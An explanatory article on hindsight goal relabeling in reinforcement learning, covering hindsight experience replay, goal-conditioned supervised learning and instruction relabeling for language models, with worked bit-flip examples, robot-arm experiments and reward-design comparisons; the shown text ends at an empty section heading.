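# Hindsight goal relabeling: treating failed attempts as successes for the goals they reached

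## What it means to relabel a failed attempt

Hindsight goal relabeling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It takes an attempt that missed its goal, replaces the goal with something the attempt did achieve, and trains the agent on the result as a success. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain it with an ice hockey example in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. A beginner shoots at the net and the puck passes it on the right. A standard algorithm learns little more than that those movements do not score. A person can also conclude that the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

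The technique matters most where success is rare, because an agent that never succeeds otherwise has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues, at OpenAI, used it to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. Researchers have since applied it to robots that follow written instructions and to language models. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put the tape there instead. They train on that run as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model's derivations that end in a wrong answer.

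### The terms, on the ice

Suppose the beginner is a robot and a coach names a target before each shot. A *state* is the positions and speeds of the puck, stick and skates at one moment. Each attempt produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in that attempt. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Since the coach may name any target, the robot needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, which receives the goal as an extra input and acts to reach it. If the coach takes a shot to show the robot how, that trajectory is a *demonstration*. An attempt by an earlier policy also becomes a demonstration when someone offers it as an example to learn from.

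A hockey coach tells a player to shoot at the net, but the puck crosses the line two metres to the right. The net is the *commanded goal*, and the spot where the puck crossed is the *achieved goal*. The designer needs a *goal map*, a function that takes a state and returns the goal achieved in it. Here the obvious goal map returns the coordinates of the puck and ignores the stick and the skates. Andrychowicz and colleagues treat a goal g as a yes-or-no test on states, written f_g(s), and require every state to pass the test for the goal that the goal map m assigns to it, so that f_g(s) = 1 whenever g = m(s).

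*Relabeling* replaces the commanded goal of a recorded attempt with another goal, usually one the attempt achieved but sometimes one it missed, since both are informative. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist, which is a successful example of walking to the dentist and a negative example of walking to the office. The paper also points out that the common form of relabeling assumes a goal map with one answer per state, and that goals such as "wash up the dishes" break this assumption. Many states satisfy such a goal, and a single state can satisfy several goals at once. In the missed shot, for example, the puck is two metres right of the net, behind the goal line and on the right half of the rink, so somebody has to choose which of these to use as the new goal.

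These problems typically use a *sparse reward*, which indicates only whether the agent has reached the goal. In the robot-arm experiments, the agent receives −1 at every step until the object is at the target, and 0 once it is. Under the commanded goal, a near miss gets the same reward as a wide one. Under the goal "two metres right", the same trajectory ends with a reward of 0, so the robot has a success to learn from. The agent can use this reward to estimate a *Q-function*, the expected future reward of taking an action in a state, given a goal.

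### Why the record survives a change of goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify the swap in half a sentence: the goal influences the agent's actions but not the dynamics of the environment. It helps to write this out. The probability of a trajectory under goal g is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step t, by two factors:

π(a_t | s_t, g) × p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The left factor is the policy, which gives the probability that the robot chooses action a_t. The right factor is the physics, which gives the probability of the next state after that action. The goal appears only in the left factor. If the coach had called for a different spot and the robot had swung the same way at the same puck, the puck would have moved the same way. So a designer who can compute the reward for any goal can keep the states and actions and recompute only the rewards.

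The left factor does change. If the robot had been told to shoot two metres right, it would probably have chosen another swing, so the relabeled trajectory comes from a policy other than the one in training. Using it requires *off-policy learning*, or learning about one policy from data that another policy collected. Only some learning algorithms can do this, so Andrychowicz and colleagues restrict their method to those.

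The argument assumes that the goal does not affect the physics. Strictly speaking, the hockey example meets this assumption only if "net" means a spot on the ice, because a real net has posts, and moving them changes what the puck can hit. The robot experiments avoid this problem because a goal there is a set of coordinates with a tolerance around it. A goalkeeper who has heard the coach's call is a worse problem. He moves toward the spot the coach named, so the same swing would have met him somewhere else under another command, and the record of that shot is not valid for a new goal.

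The idea is much older than the hockey example. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for agents whose goal keeps changing. For every state s, action a and goal g, it stores an estimate DG(s, a, g) of the number of steps to the goal if the agent starts with a and acts as well as possible afterwards. Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, gives the rule for correcting the estimate when an action has taken the agent from s to s′:

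DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g))

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The new estimate mixes the old one with the sum of one step and the best estimate from the agent's current state. The rule does not depend on which goal the agent was pursuing when it acted; Kaelbling writes that this goal "is relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". She therefore applied the correction to every possible goal after every step and named this all-goals updating. It prepares the agent for its next goal, though it does not speed up learning for the current one. Kaelbling reports that an agent with changing goals learned from an order of magnitude less data than with ordinary Q-learning, the standard method for estimating a Q-function. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals, and where that is too much she suggests updating a random or systematically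 chosen subset of them.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, credit Kaelbling with the first relabeling of this kind, as do Matthews and colleagues. Andrychowicz and colleagues do not cite her. They build on later work by Schaul and colleagues (2015), who trained a single neural network to estimate values for many goals. Their 2017 method favours goals that the trajectory went on to reach, while Kaelbling's updated all goals, reached or not. Her version fell out of use largely because it required so much computation. Matthews and colleagues have revived it with a network that outputs values for every goal at once. On a game benchmark with 512 goals, their version runs only 34 percent slower than learning about a single goal.

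### Three families of methods

*Hindsight experience replay* (HER), the method of the 2017 paper, stores past attempts, relabels them, recomputes each step's reward under the new goal, and trains a Q-function on the result. In the hockey example, the estimated value of that swing rises for the goal "two metres right". HER also keeps a copy of the attempt under the commanded goal, so the robot still learns that the swing missed the net.

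*Goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL), which Ghosh and colleagues introduced, uses no rewards or values. It treats any trajectory as a successful demonstration of how to reach its final state, and learns from it by *behavioral cloning*, supervised learning that makes a policy repeat the recorded actions. For the goal "two metres right", training raises the probability that the robot will reproduce the swing that put the puck there. The robot then makes new attempts with the updated policy and clones those as well. Unlike a Q-function, cloning can't rank one swing above another for the same spot, so it copies both in proportion to how often each appears in the data.

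*Hindsight instruction relabeling* (HIR) applies the idea to language models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, treat the instruction as the goal, the language model as the goal-conditioned policy, and each token it writes (a word or a piece of one) as an action. When the output does not fit the instruction, they rewrite the instruction so that it does, then train the model on the new pair by ordinary supervised learning. For instance, if a scoring model places an answer at about the 75 percent mark, the new instruction can be to give "an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". Changing the instruction does not change the effect of an action, since adding a token to a text gives the same longer text under any instruction. Zhang and colleagues trained on relabeled answers to reasoning problems three years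 before the 2026 arithmetic paper presented relabeling for reasoning in language as a novel extension.

### A true record and a good instruction

All three families make the same inference. The relabeled record is a true account of which actions led to an outcome, and training uses it as an instruction to act the same way when asked for that outcome. The instruction goes beyond the record because it concerns future attempts and what somebody wants from them. Whether a true record is also a good instruction, as the task's designer would judge it, depends on the goal map, how the algorithm picks the substitute goal, the learning rule, and who or what writes the label. The puck example shows how each of these can go wrong.

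Relabeling can make a lucky bounce look like a reliable shot. Suppose a robot fires a hard shot along the boards. Nine times in ten the puck ends in the corner, and the tenth time it hits a rut in the ice and skips to a spot two metres right of the net. Relabeling with the achieved goal labels nine shots "corner" and one "two metres right". Among the attempts with the second label, the shot along the boards has never failed, though its real chance of reaching that spot is one in ten. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this a survivorship bias and explains where the argument from physics no longer justifies the method. The dynamics do not depend on a goal fixed in advance, but they become statistically tied to a goal that the algorithm picked because the puck arrived there, since anyone who reads the label can infer that the bounce occurred. Kaelbling's all-goals updating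 avoids the problem because it uses all ten shots, including the nine misses, to learn about the spot.

The resulting overestimate of an action's value is *hindsight bias*. How much harm it does depends on the alternatives. If no other swing ever gets the puck to that spot, a swing that works one time in ten may be the best available, and the overestimate does no harm. It does harm when the robot also has a wrist shot that gets there eight times in ten, and the inflated estimate hides the difference. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that HER is unbiased in environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result, provided that every target is reachable from every start.

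The robot might also swing so hard that its stick snaps and the puck slides to the spot two metres right. This isn't luck, because the same swing would have the same result again. The goal map returns only the puck's coordinates, so the label is correct, and the robot learns to break a stick whenever the coach names that spot. The robot-arm experiments of 2017 use this kind of goal map. In one task, the arm has to hit a puck so that it slides along a table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. The state includes the angles and velocities of all the arm's joints, but the goal map keeps only the three numbers that give the puck's position.

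Relabeling widens this gap but did not create it, since an ordinary agent with the same reward would also get full marks for a goal scored with a broken stick. Without relabeling, a shot that snaps the stick is rewarded only if the puck hits the commanded target, whereas with relabeling, every such shot counts as a success for wherever the puck went. The obvious fix is a goal map that keeps more of the state, but that can make the goal too specific. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, observe that relabeling usually turns the reached state into an exact goal, which is too strict when success depends on only part of that state. On the rink, the fuller map would make the position of each skate part of the target, so a perfect shot from a different stance would count as a miss.

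In the last case, the label is wrong. Coordinates can be computed, but Xu and colleagues point out that when robots take instructions in language, nobody observes which instruction a run satisfied, so a person or a model has to infer it from the robot's behaviour. They use a vision-language model, which produces text from video, and warn that such a model will usually produce some instruction even when the robot only moved by accident. Suppose the hockey robot trips, its stick grazes the puck, and the puck stops far from any player. If the model labels the video "pass to the left wing", the recorded states and actions are accurate but the instruction is false, and the robot now has a demonstration that pairs tripping with that instruction.

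## Hindsight experience replay: relabeling to learn values

HER builds on experience replay, an older technique in which an agent stores its past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples of them, so that each step can be used in many updates. Each entry in the buffer is a *transition*, which consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. HER stores each transition several times, each time with a different goal attached.

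### The algorithm

Andrychowicz and colleagues repeat five steps:

1. The training program draws a starting state and a commanded goal g.
2. The agent runs an *episode*, an attempt of fixed length (50 steps in the robot tasks). It follows its current policy for g, with some random variation so that it also tries actions the policy would not choose.
3. The program computes the reward of every transition under g and stores the transition with g.
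4. For each transition, the program picks one or more substitute goals g′. The simplest choice is the goal achieved in the last state of the episode. The program computes the reward again under each g′ and stores another copy with g′.
5. The program draws random transitions from the buffer and updates the Q-function on them. In the robot tasks it made 40 updates, on 128 transitions each, after every 16 episodes.

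The reward depends on the state s′ that follows the action:

r(s, a, g) = 0 if f_g(s′) = 1, and −1 otherwise

So the action that brings an object to the target earns the 0, and so does every later action that keeps it there.

The Q-function is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the goal as input. For each sampled transition, the program computes a *Bellman target*, which adds the reward to the best value that the current Q-function gives for the next state:

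y = r(s, a, g) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)

It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a, g) and y. The discount factor γ, 0.98 in the robot experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less. The rule resembles Kaelbling's, but each step that ends short of the goal now gives a reward of −1 instead of adding 1 to a count. The same goal appears on both sides of the equation, so the network learns the value of a step toward g from later steps toward g.

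When there are only a few possible actions, the program can find the maximum value by computing the value of each, as in the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so Andrychowicz and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for the robot tasks. DDPG trains a second network to output a good action for a given state and goal, and uses that action's value in place of the maximum.

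### A worked example with three bits

The 2017 paper introduces HER with a toy problem. A state is a row of n bits, an action flips one of them, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. For example, with n = 3, a start of 000 and a commanded goal of 111, the agent might flip bit 1, then bit 2, then bit 2 again.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 100 |
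|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | flip bit 2 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | flip bit 2 | 100 | −1 | 0 |

Under the commanded goal, 111, every step earns −1, even though steps 1 and 2 brought the row closer to the goal and step 3 undid some of that progress. Under the substitute goal, 100, the row where the episode ended, the rewards are 0, −1, 0 because step 1 reached the goal, step 2 left it and step 3 returned to it. The Q-function now has differences in reward to learn from.

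The Bellman target matters when a goal is more than one step away. Suppose the program also substitutes 110, the row the agent reached after step 2, as the goal. The rewards are then −1, 0, −1. Step 1 earns −1 even though it was the right way to start. But its target also includes the best value available from 100, and the Q-function learns from step 2 that flipping bit 2 there earns 0. Once the buffer also contains other first moves, such as flipping bit 3, the Q-function can rank step 1 above them.

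Andrychowicz and colleagues tested DQN on this problem at many sizes. DQN alone solved it up to 13 bits (8,192 possible rows), and DQN with HER solved it up to 50 bits (about 10^15 rows). The researchers argue that the usual remedies for poor exploration, such as a bonus for visiting new states, would not help here because no agent could visit a useful share of so many rows. With relabeling, at least half of the trajectories the agent trains on contain a reward other than −1.

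A separate test in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) used 8 and 16 bits. DQN learned nothing at either size, while DQN with HER learned both. Plain DQN had handled 8 bits in the other experiment, so the 13-bit limit found there probably depends on the implementation. Relabeling had a large advantage in both experiments.

### From reached goals to the commanded goal

In the three-bit example, none of the relabeled transitions has 111 as its goal. The copies that keep 111 as the goal contain only rewards of −1, which show that these steps did not end at 111. HER therefore gives the agent no direct information about how to reach the commanded goal, so success there depends on generalizing from the goals it did reach.

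If the program kept its values in a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination of state, action and goal, relabeling would fill in entries for 100 and 110 but leave the entries for 111 as uninformative as before. A neural network uses the same weights for all goals. After training on many reached rows, it can learn that a good action flips a bit on which the state and the goal differ, which is also true when the goal is 111. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that the agent can learn to achieve a goal it has never observed in training.

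The 50-bit result is good evidence for this. During training, the agent visited less than a millionth of the possible rows, so nearly every target in a test was new to it. But bit-flipping is an unusually favourable case, because one simple rule covers every goal. A robot that has learned to push a box to many places on a table can probably push it to a place in between, but it is less clear that pushing teaches it anything about lifting.

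### The robot-arm experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues simulated an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and gave it three tasks. In *pushing*, the arm keeps its fingers locked and moves a box across a table to a target. In *sliding*, it hits a puck toward a target beyond its reach. In *pick-and-place*, the target is in the air, so the arm has to grasp the box. An episode counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm in sliding. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

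DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. DDPG with a bonus for rarely visited states made some progress, but only on sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly after two and a half to six hours of training on eight processor cores.

For pick-and-place, the researchers recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from it. At first, they could not train a successful policy without doing this. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without that starting state, and HER always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the recorded state was unnecessary if some targets were on the table and others in the air. A plausible reason is that targets on the table resemble goals the arm already reaches by pushing, so it practises handling the box and sometimes lifts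 it by accident. When every target is in the air, an arm that has not yet learned to grasp reaches only goals on the table, and the network has to extrapolate from those to goals in the air.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested whether HER helps when the designer cares about only one goal. With the same target in every episode, DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone. But it learned faster when the targets varied, so the paper recommends training on many goals even if only one matters.

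Finally, the researchers tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot. A separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image. The program placed a simulated box at that position, ran the policy in the simulation, and sent the simulated joint angles to the real arm at each step. The arm succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because the policy had trained on exact positions and small errors in the estimate made it fail. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Ten trials are very few, and the policy never had to react to the real box after the arm started moving, so the experiment tests whether simulated movements carry over to a real arm more than it tests control.

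### Choosing the substitute goal

The designer has to decide which achieved goals to substitute. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies. All except "final" draw k random goals for each transition. The last column shows each strategy applied to step 2 of the three-bit example, where the agent went from 100 to 110.

| Strategy | Source of the substitute goal | Possible goals for step 2 |
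|---|---|---|
| final | the last state of the episode | 100 |
| future | states that followed in the same episode | 110, 100 |
| episode | any state of the same episode | 000, 100, 110 |
| random | any state visited so far in training | for example 011, from an earlier episode |

Every strategy except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. Only "future" solved sliding almost perfectly, and it did best on all tasks with k at 4 or 8. The researchers conclude that the most valuable goals are those the agent is about to achieve.

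The three-bit example suggests why. "Episode" can assign step 2 the goal 000, which the agent had already left, so the copy earns only another −1. "Random" mostly picks goals unrelated to the step, so in a large goal space it rarely produces a reward of 0. It resembles Kaelbling's suggestion of updating a random subset of goals. "Final" avoids both problems, but in a 50-step episode the last state is far from the early steps, and its value has to propagate back through many updates. Picking goals from what happened next gives "future" its advantage, but it also causes hindsight bias where outcomes depend on chance.

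Performance got worse above k = 8, and Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of transitions that keep their commanded goal. These make up one in five transitions at k = 4, but only one in nine at k = 8. The designer will test the agent on the commanded goals, so it seems reasonable that the network needs some training on them, even when most of their rewards are −1.

The "future" strategy is equally likely to pick any later state as the goal. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning which goals are worth replaying, for instance by favouring those for which the Q-function is furthest from its Bellman target. Luu and Yoo (2021), in *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, built a method on this measure. It favours episodes with a large average gap and, within them, later states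 that produce a large gap when used as the goal. On four simulated robot tasks, it needed 2.9 times fewer samples than plain HER. Some of that gain comes from choosing better episodes, which doesn't require changing how goals are picked. Luu and Yoo's method needed only 1.3 times fewer samples than one that ranked episodes by the object's energy.

### Which reward to give

A reward that is −1 almost everywhere looks like a poor signal, and the obvious improvement is to reward the agent for getting closer. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards of this kind, known as *shaped* rewards:

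r(s, a, g) = λ · |g − s_object|^p − |g − s′_object|^p

Here s_object and s′_object are the object's positions before and after the action. With λ = 0 the agent is penalized for the remaining distance to the target, and with λ = 1 it is rewarded for reducing that distance. The researchers tried p = 1 and p = 2. The agent solved none of the three tasks with any of these rewards, with or without HER. The researchers suggest this is partly because success depends on whether the object is at the target when the episode ends, and a shaped reward measures something else. They also suggest that shaped rewards penalize clumsy early attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

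This failure did not recur when Plappert and colleagues tested a similar set of arm tasks and several tasks for a simulated robot hand with 20 independently controlled joints. HER learned from distance-based rewards, although it did better with sparse ones. They suggest that the Q-function is easier to learn when it only has to separate success from failure, and that a distance-based reward pushes the agent toward the most direct route. A hand may need to grip an object properly before turning it, which can mean moving away from the target first.

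Even among sparse rewards, the choice of numbers can matter. Instead of −1 and 0, a designer could give 0 for a miss and 1 for a success. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, compared the two. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in k actions and then stay there, with γ = 0.98:

| Actions needed | Value with −1 and 0 | Value with 0 and 1 |
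|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | −1 | 49 |
| 3 | −1.98 | 48.02 |

The values in the two columns always differ by 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 here, so in theory both rewards lead to the same choices. With rewards of −1 and 0, the value is roughly minus the number of extra steps the agent needs. Zhang and Stadie prove a version of this interpretation for continuous states, where earlier researchers had doubted that HER's values were well defined. With rewards of 0 and 1, the network also has to learn the large constant, and Zhang and Stadie report that this eventually made training diverge on the simulated arm tasks.

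Zhang and Stadie also tested a design that assigns the value 1 on arrival and ignores everything afterwards. This keeps the values small, but a puck that slides through the target gets the same value as one that stops there, so the policy does not learn to stop. The three versions differed only in their rewards, and Zhang and Stadie call rewards of −1 and 0 crucial for success. That conclusion should be limited to the arm tasks, because they also ran experiments on five tasks with a small set of possible actions, and the two reward schemes they compared did about equally well on four of them. Rewards of −1 and 0 had a clear lead only in landing a spacecraft.

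### Learning values or copying actions

Zhang and Stadie also trained GCSL on those five tasks, which allows a comparison with cloning. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. All the Q-learning columns use relabeling.

| Task | Cloning (GCSL) | Q-learning, rewards 0 and 1 | Q-learning, rewards −1 and 0 | Q-learning plus cloning | Q-learning plus selective cloning |
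|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing four rooms | 78.3 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 96.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 50.0 | 39.3 | 50.8 | 35.3 | 57.6 |
| Pushing a puck | 44.7 | 57.6 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Opening a door | 19.1 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 88.6 |
| Turning a valve | 16.8 | 22.8 | 20.2 | 16.9 | 27.9 |

Q-learning with rewards of −1 and 0 has the higher average on every task, but its lead is decisive only on the door task. The results are nearly tied on the spacecraft task, and on the valve task the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Adding cloning to Q-learning made it worse on all five tasks.

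The three-bit example shows the problem with cloning. The episode ended at 100, so for the goal 100 cloning copies all three actions, including step 2, which needlessly left the target. Q-learning gives that step a −1. An action in a relabeled trajectory is certain to be good only for reaching the next state, and over longer stretches it may be part of a detour. Zhang and Stadie's own method, which came first on every task (last column), therefore clones an action only if the Q-function estimates that it brings the agent closer to the goal by some minimum number of steps.

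### From easy goals to hard ones

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe HER as an implicit curriculum, in which nobody has to sort the goals by difficulty. An untrained arm knocks the box a few centimetres, so the first substitute goals are a few centimetres away. Once the network has learned to reach those, it does slightly better when given a more distant goal, so the box ends up further out and its new positions become the next substitute goals.

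This progression can't start until the arm moves the box. If the arm never touches the box, the goal map returns the same position at every step, so relabeling gives every action a reward of 0, which is as uninformative as −1 for every action. Zhang and Stadie tracked the share of episodes in which the achieved goal at the end differed from the one at the start, and found that this share often rose before success did.

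The progression can also stall later, when the agent's failures stay far from the target. Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, point out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance. In one of their test environments, a four-legged robot has to walk through a U-shaped maze without seeing the walls. A goal at the far end of the U may be close to the start in a straight line, and a policy that generalizes from nearby goals is likely to walk into the wall between the start and the goal. The attempts then end at the same wall, and relabeling them teaches the robot to reach places it can already reach.

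Relabeling changes what the agent learns from an attempt, but an agent that has stopped improving needs to make different attempts. A method called maximum entropy gain exploration (MEGA), which Lyu and Sato build on, temporarily replaces a distant commanded goal with a place the agent has rarely reached. The region the agent can reach grows until it covers the goals of the task. MEGA also draws its training goals from more sources than plain HER. For every transition that keeps its goal, four get a "future" goal, three get a goal from the list of past commands, one gets a goal achieved at any time in the past, and one gets the goal the agent is currently pursuing. Plain HER with k = 4 uses only original and "future" goals, in the same one-to-four ratio.

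### Where the method stands

HER remains a standard component and baseline. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with HER and several of its descendants on eight of the arm and hand tasks from 2018. Their main addition addresses the missing information about the commanded goal. For a given state, the program takes goals that the agent reached in the same episode, finds which actions the policy would take toward each, and averages the results. It then pulls the policy for the commanded goal toward this average. A second term clones the relabeled actions, and removing it hurt performance less than removing the first.

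The idea is that an action that leads somewhere useful may also be a start toward the commanded goal. Lei and colleagues have to assume that all states that satisfy the same goal offer about the same prospects for reaching other goals. This is reasonable for a robot that stands in the right place but faces the wrong way, since it can turn around. The assumption does not hold for a hockey robot that reached its goal by snapping its stick.

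In one comparison, their method succeeded in 60.5 percent of pushing attempts, against 10.2 percent for DDPG with HER. On a task where the robot hand moves its fingertips to given positions, the figures were 75.5 and 23.4 percent. Lei and colleagues do not state how much training preceded this comparison, and elsewhere they report 99.5 percent on pushing for their own method after training. HER had also solved a very similar task almost perfectly in 2017. Their method's advantage on pushing is therefore probably that it learns faster. The gain was more modest when they measured this directly, with HER needing over 6,000 training samples to reach a 45 percent success rate and their method about 4,000. On the hardest tasks, which involve turning a block around several axes, their method also had low success rates.

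Work from 2026 revisits how to choose substitute goals. The all-goals network of Matthews and colleagues avoids this choice, but it needs a separate output for each goal, which works for a game with a fixed list of goals. The possible positions of a box on a table are continuous, so they can't be listed this way unless the designer divides the table into cells. With continuous goals like these, a program still has to choose which of the positions the box reached to learn from.

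## Goal-conditioned supervised learning: imitating relabeled attempts

HER learns from failed attempts by training a Q-function. The version that Ghosh and colleagues used for comparison needs four neural networks: a policy, a Q-function, and a slowly changing copy of each to keep the Bellman targets steady. Their own method, GCSL, needs only the policy network.

### The loop

Ghosh and colleagues repeat four steps:

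1. The program draws a commanded goal g from the goals the designer cares about.
2. The agent acts for T steps under its current policy for g, and the program records the trajectory.
3. The program relabels the trajectory once for every pair of time steps. It treats the action at the earlier step as a good way to reach the state at the later step.
4. The program trains the policy on all the relabeled data collected so far, by behavioral cloning.

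In the formal version, a goal is a complete state. The policy π(a | s, g, h) also receives the *horizon* h, the number of steps left before the agent has to be at the goal. Every training example has the form

(s_t, a_t, g = s_{t+h}, h)

and training adjusts the network to make the average of log π(a_t | s_t, g, h) over these examples as large as possible.

The three-bit problem shows what this produces. Under the command 111, the agent went from 000 to 100, then to 110, and then back to 100. That attempt gives six examples:

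| State | Action to copy | Goal | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 110 | 2 |
| 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | 3 |
| 100 | flip bit 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | flip bit 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 110 | flip bit 2 | 100 | 1 |

The commanded goal, 111, is not in the table. Unlike HER, GCSL keeps no copy of the attempt under that goal, because cloning can't learn from an example of what not to do.

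A trajectory of 50 states gives 1,225 examples. The program therefore stores only the trajectories, and when it needs an example it picks a trajectory and two of its time steps at random.

### Being at the goal at the last step

GCSL is meant to maximize the probability that the agent is at the commanded goal when the attempt ends:

J(π) = average over goals g of P(s_T = g), when the agent follows π for g

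In a deterministic world, the same action in the same state always has the same result. An agent that repeats the actions of an old attempt from the same start will therefore always reach the same end state. If that state is the goal, the agent succeeds with probability 1, and no policy can do better. This is true however clumsy the attempt was and whatever its commanded goal. It also holds for any part of an attempt, since repeating the actions from step t to step t + h, starting in s_t, always leads to s_{t+h} after exactly h steps.

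This argument fails if the objective is to reach the goal by the shortest path. From the fifth row of the table, the agent learns to flip bit 2 when it is at 100, the goal is 100 and two steps remain. This is correct if only the last step counts, because every action in this problem flips a bit, so the agent has to leave 100 and come back. But it is a mistake if the aim is to arrive as early as possible, since the agent is already there. Relabeling can always supply a goal that the agent reached on time, but the agent may not have taken the shortest path to it.

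The last-step objective also has an advantage. It does not reward speed, so it favours a long route that always works over a short one that sometimes fails. This is the better choice when a robot has time to spare, for example to go around a patch of thin ice instead of crossing it.

Ghosh and colleagues' argument depends on h, but they left it out of the network's input in their main experiments. Without h, the fifth row trains the agent to leave the goal whenever it is at 100. They thought roundabout behaviour was possible in theory, but the trained agents took fairly direct routes. Supplying h sped up training on a spacecraft-landing task but made it worse on a pushing task, where the agent explored less effectively.

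### Two theorems

Ghosh and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. For the first, Theorem 3.1, they assume that a single policy π_old collected the data and that the program relabels only with the last state of each attempt. The cloning objective is then

J_GCSL(π) = average over attempts by π_old of Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, g = s_T, h = T − t)

and the theorem is

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

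Here α measures how far π has moved from π_old. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions, over all states, goals and horizons. C does not depend on π. The chance of success is at least the cloning score, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data, plus C. Raising the cloning score while staying close to π_old therefore raises this lower bound.

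The proof starts with only the attempts that hit their commanded goal. An existing result about policy search gives a lower bound on performance based on the log-probability of those attempts. The proof then adds the attempts that missed, each under its new label. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the added terms can only lower the total. The result is still a valid lower bound, but it can be far below the true performance. Ghosh and colleagues show that the gap from this step disappears if the agent never misses, or if the attempts that miss look just like the attempts that hit.

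Theorem 3.2 is stronger but covers fewer cases. It assumes a deterministic world and a data-collecting policy that gives every action some probability. Let π* be the best policy for J, and let π̃* be the policy that maximizes the cloning objective exactly. If the learned policy π differs from π̃* by at most ε in every state, for every goal and horizon, then

J(π*) − J(π) < εT

Two policies that disagree with probability at most ε at each step will disagree somewhere in T steps with probability at most εT. If they never disagree, they end in the same state, because the world is deterministic. With T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the learned policy's probability of reaching the goal is within 5 percentage points of the best policy's. With ε = 0.02, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The limit on disagreement must also hold in every state, including those the agent has hardly visited.

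### Tests on five simulated tasks

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on crossing four connected rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, opening a cabinet door to a given angle, and turning a valve with a nine-jointed claw. Each attempt lasted 50 steps. The agent acted at random for the first 10,000 steps, then took the action its policy rated most probable. The researchers trained each method five times and measured the agent's distance from the goal at the last step.

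The researchers compared GCSL with TD3-HER, which combines HER with an improved form of DDPG, and with PPO, a widely used algorithm that doesn't relabel. GCSL ended much closer to the goal than both on the pushing and valve tasks, and slightly closer on the spacecraft task. PPO did slightly better than GCSL on the door task. The researchers also tested nine settings of network size and number of updates per step, and GCSL's results varied less across them than TD3-HER's.

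GCSL can also learn from demonstrations without any change to the algorithm. When Ghosh and colleagues added 200 expert trajectories for the pushing task, each for a different goal, to the data, GCSL improved faster than it had from scratch. TD3-HER, which needed a separate procedure to train its Q-function on the same demonstrations, hardly improved on the policy it had cloned from them.

Other variants show which parts of the loop matter:

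| Change to GCSL | Result |
|---|---|
| Relabel only pairs at most 3 steps apart | worse performance |
| Collect all data with random actions | much slower learning |
| Keep only the latest 10,000 transitions | slower learning |

The comparison with HER probably overstates GCSL's advantage. The researchers trained the Q-function in TD3-HER with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, after which the attempt ended, so nothing in training rewarded staying there. They then scored TD3-HER on where it was at the last step. In Zhang and Stadie's later comparison on the same kinds of task, Q-learning with rewards of −1 and 0 had higher averages than GCSL, but they also used a different Q-learning algorithm, so the reward may not fully explain the difference. The evidence for GCSL's simplicity and its tolerance of different settings is stronger than the evidence for its lead over HER.

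### Averaging, then reweighting

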